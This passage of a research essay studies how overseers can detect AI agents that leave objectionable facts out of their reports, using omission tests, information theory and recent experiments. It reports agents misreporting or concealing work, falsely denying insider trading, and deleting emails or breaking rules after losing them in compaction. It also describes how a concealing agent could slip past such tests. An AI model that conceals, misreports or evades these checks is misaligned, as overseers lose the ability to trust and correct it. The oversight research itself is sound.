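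In *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) combine all three demands by looking for a summary T that is short, relevant and independent of S. Formally, T maximises I(T;Y) subject to I(X;T) ≤ R and I(S;T) = 0. Others had already studied perfect privacy under a rate limit. Zhong and colleagues add a numerical method for cases where the limit is tight enough to affect the answer, and they prove that, under certain conditions, it converges to an approximate solution of the usual first-order conditions. That solution need not be the best summary overall.

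Zhong and colleagues test the method on one small synthetic distribution. The record takes four equally likely values that form two pairs, and S reveals only which pair came up. Y is a yes-or-no variable whose chance of being "yes" is 0.4 or 0.2 in the first pair and 0.3 or 0.1 in the second. A summary that states only whether the record has the higher or lower chance of "yes" within its pair reveals nothing about S. By direct calculation, it keeps about 0.039 of the 0.051 bits that the full record carries about Y. Zhong and colleagues similarly find that perfect privacy sacrifices only a moderate amount of relevant information at the rates they tried.

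The example was favourable because most of the record's information about Y was unrelated to S. When Y depends heavily on S, a report with perfect privacy can include little about Y. Whether the billing service is safe to deploy depends partly on the two skipped tests, so a report that hid them completely would be less useful for answering that question. But if an evaluator scores reports on how well they cover the migration in general, a funnel could score almost as well as an honest summary.

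Perfect privacy also applies only to the report on its own. Suppose a one-bit report gives a 1 for clean successes and for failures with a violation, and a 0 for everything else. One run in ten has a violation whichever bit the overseer receives, so the report alone tells her nothing about violations. But if she also checks whether each run succeeded, she can work out exactly which runs had one. To know what an agent has kept from her, an overseer should therefore count what she can learn by combining its report with her other sources.

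### The budget test

At one bit and w = 3, the overseer's best option is a report of the result alone, which also reveals nothing about the violation. An honest agent and a concealing one would therefore send the same report, and she couldn't tell them apart from any number of one-bit reports.

The honest and concealing agents differ once the report has room for two bits. The honest agent adds the violation to the result, which lowers the overseer's expected loss from 0.3 to zero. A funnel sets a minimum on disclosure rather than a maximum, and if r is still 1 bit, the result alone meets that minimum. The concealing agent can therefore leave the extra room empty or fill it by restating the result.

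This suggests a budget test. The overseer takes a run whose record contains an objectionable fact that the report left out, lets the summariser write a longer report, and checks whether the fact appears. If it still doesn't, the length limit is a much weaker explanation for the omission.

| Summariser | Room for one bit | Room for two bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with w = 3 | Result | Result and violation |
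| Honest, with w = 10 | Violation | Result and violation |
| Bottleneck with only the result as Y | Result | Result |
| Funnel for the violation, with r = 1 bit | Result | Result |

The bottleneck in the third row omits violations just as the funnel does, but only because its designer didn't list them among the things that mattered, not because anyone meant to hide them. Before running the test, the overseer should therefore tell the summariser that violations matter.

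A funnel may also release the violation late, so finding it in a longer report doesn't clear the agent. This happens when the overseer raises r by requiring more information, as well as allowing more room. Asoodeh and Calmon show that a funnel must leak at least r − H(X|S) bits about S, where H(X|S) is the information in the record that is unrelated to S. In the two-fact example, H(X|S) is 1 bit, so setting r to 1.2 forces the report to reveal 0.2 of the 0.47 bits about the violation, and setting it to 1.47 forces it to reveal all of them. For the billing agent, H(X|S) is nearly the whole record, so the agent could describe the migration for dozens of pages before it had to mention the skipped tests, and by then the engineer might have stopped reading.

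An honest summariser may rank the violation last. Suppose each fact takes ten words and the summariser considers the skipped tests the fortieth most important fact. They will first appear when the limit reaches 400 words, so a check that doubled the limit from 150 to 300 would wrongly count against the summariser. The overseer can partly correct for this by recording the length at which each fact first appears. If the skipped tests appear much later than harmless facts that she considers less important, the summariser either disagrees with her about importance or is withholding them.

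### Summarisers that don't use the extra room

The budget test also assumes that an honest summariser will use extra room to add information. He and colleagues asked compressor models with no apparent reason to hide anything for summaries of three, six or nine sentences. Asking for more sentences produced longer summaries, but didn't much change the accuracy of answers based on them or the estimated information they carried. The compressors had the question in advance, so three sentences may already have held everything relevant they could find. An agent writing a general report has more to add, but if an honest agent padded its longer reports, the budget test would wrongly count against it.

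A follow-up question seems to help more. In another of their experiments, the predictor model could query the compressor for missing information. A second round of exchange raised the estimated information, but a third did not raise it further.

He and colleagues estimated this information by comparing each summary with several possible source documents. They calculated how probable the summary was given its own document, and its average probability across all the documents in the sample. The estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the summaries. A summary that fits every document equally well scores zero, and one that could only have come from its own document scores close to the maximum. Very small models sometimes assigned high probabilities to nonsense, so for most of the work He and colleagues used a separate model with 7 or 8 billion parameters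 to calculate the probabilities.

By this estimate, summaries from larger compressors carried up to 5.4 times as much information about the source as those from smaller ones. On a collection of web pages, summaries with more information also tended to make the correct answers easier for a model to predict. The correlation between information and perplexity, which measures how much the correct answer surprises the model, was −0.84. A developer choosing between compressors could reasonably use the estimate as a first check before testing them on a particular task.

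The estimate's main weakness for an overseer is its low maximum. It cannot exceed log N for a sample of N documents. He and colleagues used 20 documents, so their maximum was about 4.3 bits, just enough to identify one document out of 20. On the synthetic patient records, the largest compressors from two of the three model families reached this maximum. Their summaries were distinctive enough to match to the right patient, but the score could not measure what else they kept or lost.

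He and colleagues describe a failure involving a patient whose cancer had spread to her brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bones. The question was where it had spread. The summary gave her name, her date of birth and much of her treatment, and it mentioned the brain tumour and the lymph nodes, which came up often in the record. It covered the other five sites with the phrase "multiple metastases". The summary was easy to match to its patient but had lost most of the answer. A funnel algorithm would also replace specific statements with a vaguer one, but nothing suggests that this compressor had anything to gain from the vagueness.

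An exact measurement of I(X;T) would still not show which facts a summary had lost. If a record consists of ten independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to go either way, a summary that drops one of them keeps nine bits, whichever fact it drops. Rare facts barely affect the total. A violation that occurs in one run out of a thousand contributes about 0.011 bits, so a summariser could omit every such violation with almost no effect on its score. The overseer would need to measure I(S;T), where S is whether a violation occurred. She could, for example, have someone guess from each report whether there had been one, but she could score those guesses only on runs where she already knew the answer.

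## Theory: omissions that follow what the overseer would object to

An overseer who can't quantify her losses can still check whether an agent omits objectionable facts more often than comparable harmless ones. The engineer could check this using a month of billing runs, without knowing what the agent gained by its omissions. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which harmless facts are comparable to the objectionable ones.

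### Headlines and details

For each fact in the record, let J be 1 if the fact is objectionable and 0 if it isn't, and let M be 1 if the report omits it. Let C be the fact's class, where facts in the same class matter about equally to the task and take about as many words to state. The gap in class c is

gap(c) = P(M = 1 | J = 1, C = c) − P(M = 1 | J = 0, C = c)

The conditional omission test counts a gap above zero as a sign of concealment. If the gap is zero in every class, then I(M; J | C) = 0, so among facts of the same class, knowing whether a fact is objectionable doesn't help predict whether the report omits it. The overseer still needs the gap itself, because mutual information doesn't show the gap's direction and is also positive for an agent that takes special care to report objectionable facts.

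In a constructed example, the month's records contain 400 facts, which the engineer sorts into headlines and details. The agent omits 10% of the headlines and 60% of the details, whether or not she would object to them.

| Class | Objectionable facts omitted | Other facts omitted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0 |
| Details | 36 of 60 (60%) | 72 of 120 (60%) | 0 |
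| All facts | 38 of 80 (47.5%) | 92 of 320 (28.75%) | 18.75 points |

Overall, the agent omits objectionable facts much more often than other facts, but only because three quarters of the objectionable facts are details, compared with three eighths of the others.

Now suppose the agent omits 90% of the objectionable details and omits everything else at the same rates as before. It omits 54 of those 60 details instead of 36, so the gap among details is 30 points. The overall gap rises to 41.25 points, of which 18.75 still come from the mix of headlines and details and 22.5 come from the 18 extra omissions.

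A raw comparison can also hide selective omission. If 60 of the 80 objectionable facts were headlines and 200 of the 320 others were details, this second agent would omit 30% of objectionable facts and 41.25% of the others. It would seem unusually candid, although its omission rate for details would still be 30 percentage points higher when they were objectionable.

A gap is weak evidence unless the engineer has a fair number of objectionable details to check. If each omission is independent, an agent that omits 60% of all details will omit all of five objectionable ones about 8% of the time, and all of ten about 0.6% of the time. Ten details from one night would be weaker evidence, since the agent may have dropped a whole subject at once.

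### Missing at random

Statisticians have a similar problem when people skip survey questions. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) asks when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. The answer depends on whether the data are "missing at random", meaning that, given the values the analyst can see, the gaps would have been equally probable whatever the missing values were. If the gaps don't depend on any of the data, seen or unseen, the data are "missing completely at random".

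Suppose the agent fills in a form each night with the line "Tests skipped: yes or no", and the true answer is yes one night in ten. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to leave the line blank, the answers are missing completely at random. If it leaves the line blank more often after long runs, and the form also gives the running time, they are missing at random, because among runs of the same length the agent is no more likely to omit a yes than a no. If it leaves the line blank on 90% of the nights when the answer is yes and on 50% of the others, they are missing not at random. The conditional omission test looks for this last pattern among facts of the same class, rather than runs of the same length.

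Rubin showed that an analyst using likelihood or Bayesian methods can ignore the cause of the gaps if the data are missing at random and the parameters that govern the gaps are distinct from the ones she wants to estimate. Under those conditions, the engineer could use the completed lines alone to estimate how often the agent skips tests. With the selective agent, her estimate would be much too low, because only one completed line in 46 (about 2.2%) has a yes, while one blank in six would have a yes if it were filled in.

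She also couldn't discover her mistake by studying the forms. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove that any model in which data are missing not at random has a counterpart in which they are missing at random and which fits the observed data equally well. Here, the counterpart is an agent that skips tests on only one night in 46 and leaves the line blank on 54% of nights at random. Both agents produce a blank on 54% of nights, a no on 45% and a yes on 1%. They differ only in what happened on the nights with a blank, so somebody has to check the record for at least a sample of those nights to tell the agents apart. A free-form report makes the problem worse because an omitted fact doesn't leave a blank.

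Statisticians have disagreed about whether "missing at random" describes one set of data or the process behind it. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) describes an exchange between Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle about a study that happened to have no gaps. Heitjan called its data missing at random because the definition he used covers only the gaps that occurred. Diggle disagreed because a measurement's value affected its chance of being missing, even though none was missing this time. Similarly, an agent that leaves the line blank only after skipping tests will fill in every form in a week when it skips none. The engineer should use Diggle's reading, since she wants to know what the agent will do after it next skips a test.

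### Who decides what counts as a detail

An agent that writes the report also decides which facts to treat as important. Suppose the engineer would call 40 of the 80 objectionable facts headlines, but the agent treats 20 of those as details. The omission rates under the agent's classification match those in the table, with no gap in either class. But under the engineer's classification, the agent has omitted 14 of 40 objectionable headlines, or 35%, compared with 10% of other headlines. An agent could therefore pass the test by treating whatever it wanted to leave out as a detail.

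One remedy is to have someone other than the agent rate how important each fact is, before seeing the reports and without knowing which facts are objectionable. The last condition is hard to meet, since a reviewer who rates the skipped tests as important probably does so because she would object to them.

It may be better to compare how often the agent reports the same fact under different rules. The engineer could run the same job under a rule that forbids skipping failed tests and under one that allows it. The skipped tests would take as many words to mention in both cases and pose the same risk to the billing service, but she would object to them only under the first rule. A concealing agent should mention them less often under that rule. The rule may also change how often the agent skips tests, so she should count only the runs in which it did.

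### When equal treatment is not enough

An honest agent should mention skipped tests more often when the rule forbids skipping them, because the engineer then has more reason to care. A gap of zero may therefore be a failure. In the table, the even-handed agent omits 36 of the 60 objectionable details. An agent that put the engineer's needs first might omit only six of them and make room by omitting 30 more of the harmless ones. Its reports would be the same length, but it would omit 10% of objectionable details and 85% of harmless ones, a gap of −75 points.

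This seems right, but the test is still useful. A positive gap is evidence that the omissions follow the overseer's objections, and avoidable loss can measure the harm done by an agent that treats all details alike. Neither measure can show why an agent has a gap of zero. The agent may not know what the overseer objects to, or it may know and withhold part of what it would otherwise report.

The engineer could check by asking the agent to summarise another agent's record. If it omitted 10% of the objectionable details from that record but 60% from its own, she could no longer easily attribute the higher rate to a failure to recognise such details.

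### Errors in one direction

Suppose two agents each give the wrong number of passing tests in 20 reports. One overstates it ten times and understates it ten times, while the other overstates it every time. If their errors are the same size, a measure that ignores direction scores the two agents equally. But if errors were equally likely to go either way, all 20 would make the agent look better only about once in a million tries.

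*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for a simulated stock trader. A model that has traded on inside information can keep its gains by falsely denying it, but a model that hasn't gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model favours the false denial much more than the false confession, its errors aren't just random. Shkolnikov compares the scores the model gives to possible answers, because models choose their words partly at random and sometimes produce an answer they scored as unlikely.

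One-sided errors are not always concealment, as with the summariser that learned from reports that seldom mentioned violations. Models also tend to overstate the findings of scientific papers they summarise, though they have no evident stake in doing so. A stricter test is whether a model's preference for a deceptive answer changes with what it could gain by misleading the reader. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov finds evidence that changing what the recipient knows can change this preference.

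The engineer could try something similar by telling the agent that she has already seen the skipped tests. We would expect an honest agent to then mention them less often, because she already knows about them, and a concealing agent to mention them more often, because it has less reason to leave them out. An agent that liked to appear thorough might confuse the result.

### Whether concealment requires intention

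Counting omissions reveals a pattern over many reports, but classifying a single report requires a definition of deception, and researchers disagree about whether that definition should mention intention. Many avoid the question. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) summarises an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception.

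*Deception* in the usual philosophical sense means intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that this covers leaving information out without saying anything false, but doesn't cover misleading someone by accident. In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turned the idea into a definition that refers only to behaviour, so that a program can check it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a small war game.

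Suppose a signaller is strong nine times in ten and knows whether it is strong or weak. Its opponent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak, but sees only whether the signaller defends or retreats. The signaller gains 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The signaller's best policy is always to defend, and the opponent's is to attack only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating, because the opponent would attack.

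The definition has three conditions:

- The signaller intentionally causes the opponent's decision. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would prefer to retreat and collect 3. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.
- The opponent has a false belief. It acts as it would if it had seen a strong signaller, and it would have acted differently if it had seen a weak one.
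- The signaller doesn't share that belief.

A weak signaller that defends meets all three. The opponent counts as deceived even though it knows the odds and makes the best choice it can. Under the same definition, the agent that committed to mentioning only 53% of violations would be deceiving the overseer whenever she accepted a run with a violation, even though she knew its policy.

The billing agent meets the intention condition if it would have mentioned the skipped tests had the engineer been certain to accept the change, because then it left them out to win her acceptance. If it would have left them out anyway because it had run out of words, it didn't intend to deceive her. To test this, she could tell the agent on some nights that she had already approved the change, but this would also alter the report's purpose, so even an honest agent might write something different.

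Sahbane and colleagues also tried two methods of training signallers that don't deceive. The first removes the signaller's influence on its opponent during training, so that it gains nothing by misleading the opponent. This produced an honest signaller in the war game, but in another game, where the signaller could score only by influencing the other player's guess, it learned nothing. An agent that never benefits from what its reader concludes has no reason to conceal information, but it may also have no reason to provide it. The second method rejects any policy that deceives in even one possible situation. It worked in both games, but it had to check every situation, which is hardly possible for agents that write reports.

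The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats a system as deceptive if its signals lead the receiver to form false beliefs and take actions that benefit the system, whether or not the system intends this. This definition makes harmful patterns easier to count, but it may include behaviour that nobody would call deceptive. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, and those cases count as deceitful under a definition based on single outcomes. They would not count under the conditional omission test, because the second toss doesn't depend on the first.

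Other researchers think deception requires mental states of some kind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a system with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone, but concedes that beliefs can be much harder to attribute to language models than to people or animals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) asks for evidence that a model privately keeps an accurate picture while it misleads someone, and advises caution with words like "deception" when an experiment can't establish both.

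Sometimes a model's own writing contains evidence of a plan to conceal. In an example from *When Agents Collude* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, plays a trader that acts on an insider tip. In its private reasoning, it plans a report "tactfully omitting any reference to insider information", and the report then attributes the trade to public market data. When its manager asks, it falsely claims to have relied solely on public data, which is more than an omission. This is fairly direct evidence of a plan to conceal, but Shkolnikov would point out that the experiment supplied the role and the temptation, so it doesn't show that the model would form such a plan unprompted.

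### Leaving out a known fact

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines concealment by what the agent knew instead of what it intended. Under this definition, an agent conceals if it leaves a material fact it already knew out of a report that implies completeness or otherwise calls for that fact. Silence alone doesn't count as concealment, and neither does failing a task and reporting it honestly.

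The rule counts a failure at turn 6 as known only from turn 7, because an agent writes each message before it sees the results of the commands in that message. If the agent reports success at turn 6 and the command then fails, the claim may be false, but the agent wasn't hiding a known failure. It may be hiding the failure if it lists only its successes at turn 7. If the agent later corrects the report, the event no longer counts.

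Zhang and colleagues label explicit false statements as falsification, and evasive or minimising language about a known problem as equivocation. A statement that all ten files were imported, when only eight were, counts only as falsification, not also as concealment of the two failures. Falsification requires a contradiction with the record but no proof of earlier knowledge. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim similarly, requiring only a contradiction between the report and the agent's own record.

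The definitions disagree about several versions of the billing report:

| What the agent does | Intent to mislead | AgentDecept's rules | Contradiction with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies skipping tests, to win acceptance | Counts | Counts, as falsification | Counts |
| Leaves out the skipped tests, to win acceptance | Counts | Counts, if the report implies completeness | Doesn't count |
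| Leaves them out from habit, though it knows about them | Doesn't count | Counts, if the report implies completeness | Doesn't count |
| Denies skipping tests because it has lost track of them | Doesn't count | Counts, as falsification | Counts |
| Leaves out a fault that it never noticed | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

A definition based on intent fits the ordinary meaning of concealment best, but it is the hardest to apply. A definition based on contradiction with the record is the easiest to check, but it misses every report that misleads only by omission. The knowledge rule is a reasonable compromise for an overseer, because unreported skipped tests are a problem whether the agent hid them on purpose or simply never mentions such things. But the rule sets a low bar for knowledge. It counts an agent as knowing a fact once the fact has reached it, presumably even if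 the agent later lost that fact in compaction.

To see how often agents break these rules, Zhang and colleagues built 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping, payment and other everyday applications. Each task pressures the agent, for example with a conflicting order from someone in authority, a corrupted file, or a threat to its future use, but an honest response is always possible. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each agent's statements with its record three times, and at least two of the verdicts had to agree.

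| Model | Runs judged deceptive | Share | Concealment cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 472 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 405 | 1.7% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 of 466 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 29 of 465 | 6.2% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59 of 466 | 12.7% | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 66 of 465 | 14.2% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 of 414 | 15.0% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77 of 468 | 16.5% | 15 |
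| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 114 of 459 | 24.8% | 18 |

Across all nine models, the judge agreed on a type for 414 deceptive runs. It classed 343 as falsification, 69 as concealment and two as equivocation. Falsification was about five times as common as concealment, partly because the rules counted a false claim about a fact as falsification even when the run also omitted that fact.

In one of the concealment cases, the user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some songs on Spotify and remove others. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. In another case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that a resignation letter it had to send was empty, wrote replacement text and attached the altered file without mentioning the substitution.

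The ranking calls for some caution because the judge also assessed its own model's runs, and it reached no firm verdict on about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its system flagged doubtful cases for human review, but people may not have reviewed them. The rates cover only tasks with pressure, so they can't be used to tell how much the pressure contributed.

The results also don't show whether omissions follow what the user would object to. The judge looked for material facts that the agents had misleadingly left out, but didn't count omitted harmless facts of similar importance. An agent that omitted 60% of both kinds of fact would break the knowledge rule fairly often and still have a gap of zero.

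### Deception and confusion

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, tries to distinguish deceptive agents from confused ones by where information is lost. A confused agent has the wrong goal but acts on it openly, so the loss is between the goal its developers intended and the goal it has. Young's example is a gardening system that equates beauty with symmetry and explains its hexagonal beds of tulips to the owner. A deceptive agent hides its goal when someone is watching, so the loss is between its goal and its behaviour. Young's example here is a gardening system whose only goal is to save itself work, which plants native flowers before the owner visits and lets the garden revert to grass afterwards.

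Write G for the agent's goal, B for its behaviour and O for whether anyone is evaluating it (1 if so, 0 if not). Deception then has the signature

I(G; B | O = 1) ≪ I(G; B | O = 0)

For a confused agent, the two sides are about equal. An overseer who sees the agent only under evaluation can't tell which kind it is, because both kinds may behave identically there.

Reports don't fit this scheme easily, because agents normally write them for somebody to read. We could treat an agent's private working notes as the unobserved case. Suppose the billing agent intends to repair the failed tests in half of the runs, and in the other half intends only to stop them from failing. It writes "all active tests pass" in its report either way, but records its intention in its notes. The notes then carry one bit of information about its goal and the report carries none, which matches Young's signature.

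An honest agent could produce the same result if a word limit made its report shorter than its notes. The engineer could allow the same length for both, but notes and reports also serve different purposes. An agent needs to record the skipped tests to continue its work, and it may honestly misjudge whether the engineer needs to know about them.

The inequality can be reversed when agents conceal violations. Suppose half of a group of agents want to hide violations from the overseer and half don't, and we examine only runs with a violation. All the agents record the violation in their notes, but only those that don't want to hide it include it in their reports. We can therefore identify each agent's goal from its report but not from its notes. This is clearly concealment, yet behaviour carries more information about the goal when the overseer is looking. Young's signature suits agents that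 hide what they want to do, but it can fail for agents whose goal concerns the report itself. It also requires goals that vary, because both sides of the inequality are zero for a single model with one fixed goal.

Young acknowledges that it is hard to measure a language model's goal or whether it thinks it is being evaluated, and proposes an experiment with a simple item-collecting agent but reports no results. The more useful idea for an overseer is to change only what the agent expects. The engineer could request two 150-word summaries of the same record, telling the agent once that a reviewer will check the summary against the log and once that nobody will. If the skipped tests appeared reliably only when the agent expected a check, neither the word limit nor an inability to recognise their importance would explain their omission from the other summary. If they appeared in neither summary,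 the agent might have misjudged their importance, or it might not have believed that anyone would check.

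## Experiments on summaries written without an evident motive

Before the engineer blames her agent for a damaging omission, she needs to know how often models make such omissions when they have nothing to gain. Several recent experiments give some idea. In most of them, a model shortens material in which it has no obvious stake, and the experimenters measure how the shortened version affects whoever relies on it.

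### Rules that disappear in compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) studies compaction, in which a model condenses an agent's history into a short summary. In each test, an agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and then works through a long run of harmless tasks. After compaction, the agent gets a request that would break the rule. The agent must respond with a single command, so a program can check for a violation by reading, for example, the address on the email.

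Chen tested seven models on nine tasks, with three repetitions under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. No model broke the rule while it was still in view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. GLM-5.1 still kept to every rule after compaction, and Gemini 3.5 Flash broke one in 4% of episodes, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke one in 59%.

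To check that the missing rule was responsible, Chen had a separate model judge whether each summary still contained it, using episodes from five of the seven models. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Those episodes include some in which Chen had planted text to distort the summary. However, a vote among three judges on 81 compaction episodes gave almost the same split, 0% of 18 against 40% of 63. (One judge answered "dropped" every time, so the vote really depended on the other two.)

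In a more direct check, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in a long, uncompressed history, so length alone wasn't the problem. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without the rule, and never did when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs for each pair. The table gives the share of runs with a violation.

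| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed robust, but it broke the rule in about half of its runs when it worked from another model's summary. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. This seems slightly too strong, because with DeepSeek's summaries the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% across agents. But every agent did fairly well with GLM's summaries, and an agent can only guess at a rule that is missing from its summary.

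Almost all of the increase in violations involved rules specific to one organisation. For five "soft" rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write only in English, violations rose from 0% to 50%. For four "hard" rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, they rose by only 6 percentage points. These figures don't show which rules the summaries left out. The summaries may have dropped the hard rules just as often, with the agents still following them because of their training. An overseer who tested compaction only with dangerous requests could therefore wrongly conclude that the summaries preserved her rules.

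### Why the rule goes missing

The summariser in these tests had no particular reason to drop the rule, since it wrote the summary before the forbidden request arrived. Chen's explanation is that compaction is meant to keep the task going, and an old standing rule isn't part of the current step. In a comparison of methods, deleting the oldest messages, which involves no motive or judgement about content, led to violations in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for summaries written by a model. A method that always kept the oldest message led to no violations, because that message contained the rule.

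Chen also varied the length of the summary, which helps test whether the rule was left out for lack of space. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. We would expect this from a summariser that describes the state of the task first and adds the rule if there is space.

Much of the loss at 15 words was probably unavoidable. The rules took about 47 tokens to state in full, or perhaps 35 words, so only an abbreviated version could have fitted. At 300 words, a full statement would have used about an eighth of the space, yet 12% of the summaries still left it out, and the length limit does not explain those omissions well. The summariser may have ranked the rule below the other content, or failed to identify it as something the agent would need again. The sweep stopped at 300 words, so we don't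 know whether longer summaries would all have included the rule. An overseer who assumed that no innocent omissions would remain at 300 words would have wrongly accused these summarisers of concealment about 12% of the time.

Summaries also omit rules when the prompt explicitly asks for them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. The compaction prompt told the model to keep any constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules out of three, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely came back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

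Some agents in that experiment may have had a motive to omit the rule against cheating, because they had started to cheat before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues point out that a cheating agent has little incentive to restate the rule. They also examined 44 real coding sessions and extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

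This pattern has an innocent explanation, even though it looks self-serving for the agent to keep its assignment and lose its restrictions. The agent needs the assignment to continue working, but it doesn't need the restrictions. The two kinds of instruction therefore don't belong in the same class for the conditional omission test, and the difference between them can't count as a gap.

An agent that loses a restriction can do damage. Goldman (2026) reported that in February 2026 an agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, although she had told it to ask first. According to Yue, whom Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

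Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduced the situation with a smaller open-weight model. In 100 sessions, the model deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the model deleted emails in 28 of these. It also did so in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. Keeping the instruction therefore greatly reduced violations but didn't eliminate them, whereas Chen found none when the summary kept it.

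### Constraint pinning

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The software that runs the agent copies the rules into a separate store, which compaction can't change, and inserts them word for word after every summary. It also checks that the new context still contains them. With pinning, violations after ordinary compaction fell to 0% for all seven models. The agents didn't become too cautious either. In a test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the history.

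Wang and colleagues built a similar remedy, in which a small model reads only the user's messages and keeps a running list of instructions. The software attaches this list to each summary. The list retained over 90% of the instructions, while the ordinary summaries in their main tests retained 17% on average. Both remedies resemble the report form with a fixed space for each subject, because they keep space for the rule separate from space for the task.

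Pinning requires a rule that someone can quote, so it can't protect an expectation that nobody wrote down. It is also of limited use for the agent's final report. The engineer can't know in advance that the agent will skip two tests, so she can't pin that fact. She can pin an instruction to report skipped tests. The agent will then still have the instruction when it writes the report, but it may not follow it.

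### Summaries that change an investment decision

A summary can also mislead by keeping the main facts and dropping what qualifies them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using documents from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms. The documents were 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. Models compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

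Two other models then played the investor. Each read either the original or the summary and, based on that document, estimated the probability that the shares would rise by more than 5% over the next quarter, fall by more than 5%, or do neither. Lee and colleagues averaged three readings and took the most probable outcome as the decision.

When these models reread the original, they changed their decision for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls. When they read summaries by GPT-5.4-mini instead, they changed it for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls. Summaries from each of the four models that Lee and colleagues compared changed decisions at more than twice the rereading rate.

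Much of this loss was avoidable. Another prompt required GPT-5.4-mini to keep the comparisons and caveats that gave each point its meaning, still within 20 bullet points and almost the same number of tokens. The rate of changed decisions fell to 21.2% for filings and 22.1% for calls. If each changed decision counts as a loss of 1, the original summaries of filings had an avoidable loss of at least 0.10 per document, and nothing suggests that the summariser gained from it.

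Lee and colleagues split the filings into individual facts and labelled each one a headline result, context for interpreting a headline, or boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. Adding the missing context to summaries that had changed a decision restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in only 16% to 19%. Missing context was therefore part of the cause, but adding it back wasn't enough in most cases.

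In one earnings call, Lockheed Martin's management described Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, as an opportunity it couldn't yet quantify, and warned that older programmes might still cause problems. GPT-5.4-mini's summary listed munitions and Golden Dome as the "main new upside" and left out the warning, choices an investor relations department might have made on purpose. One of the investor models gave a neutral verdict on the original and an optimistic one on this summary.

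Some of the summarising models also pushed decisions towards pessimism, and others towards optimism. When two models summarised the same document, their summaries led to different decisions about a quarter of the time. This variety makes a shared motive unlikely. But an investor who used only one model would see errors mostly in one direction, and might reasonably suspect that someone had intended the bias.

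On a subset of 150 documents, Lee and colleagues allowed summaries of five to 40 bullet points. Longer summaries moved the estimated probabilities less but still changed decisions well above the rereading rate. This is a looser budget test than Chen's because it tracks the reader's decision rather than whether a particular fact appears. The readers were fairly small models, and their decisions based on the full documents may not have been right. The experiment measures whether a summary leads to the same decision as its source, which is what someone who reads only the summary relies on.

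### Science summaries that claim too much

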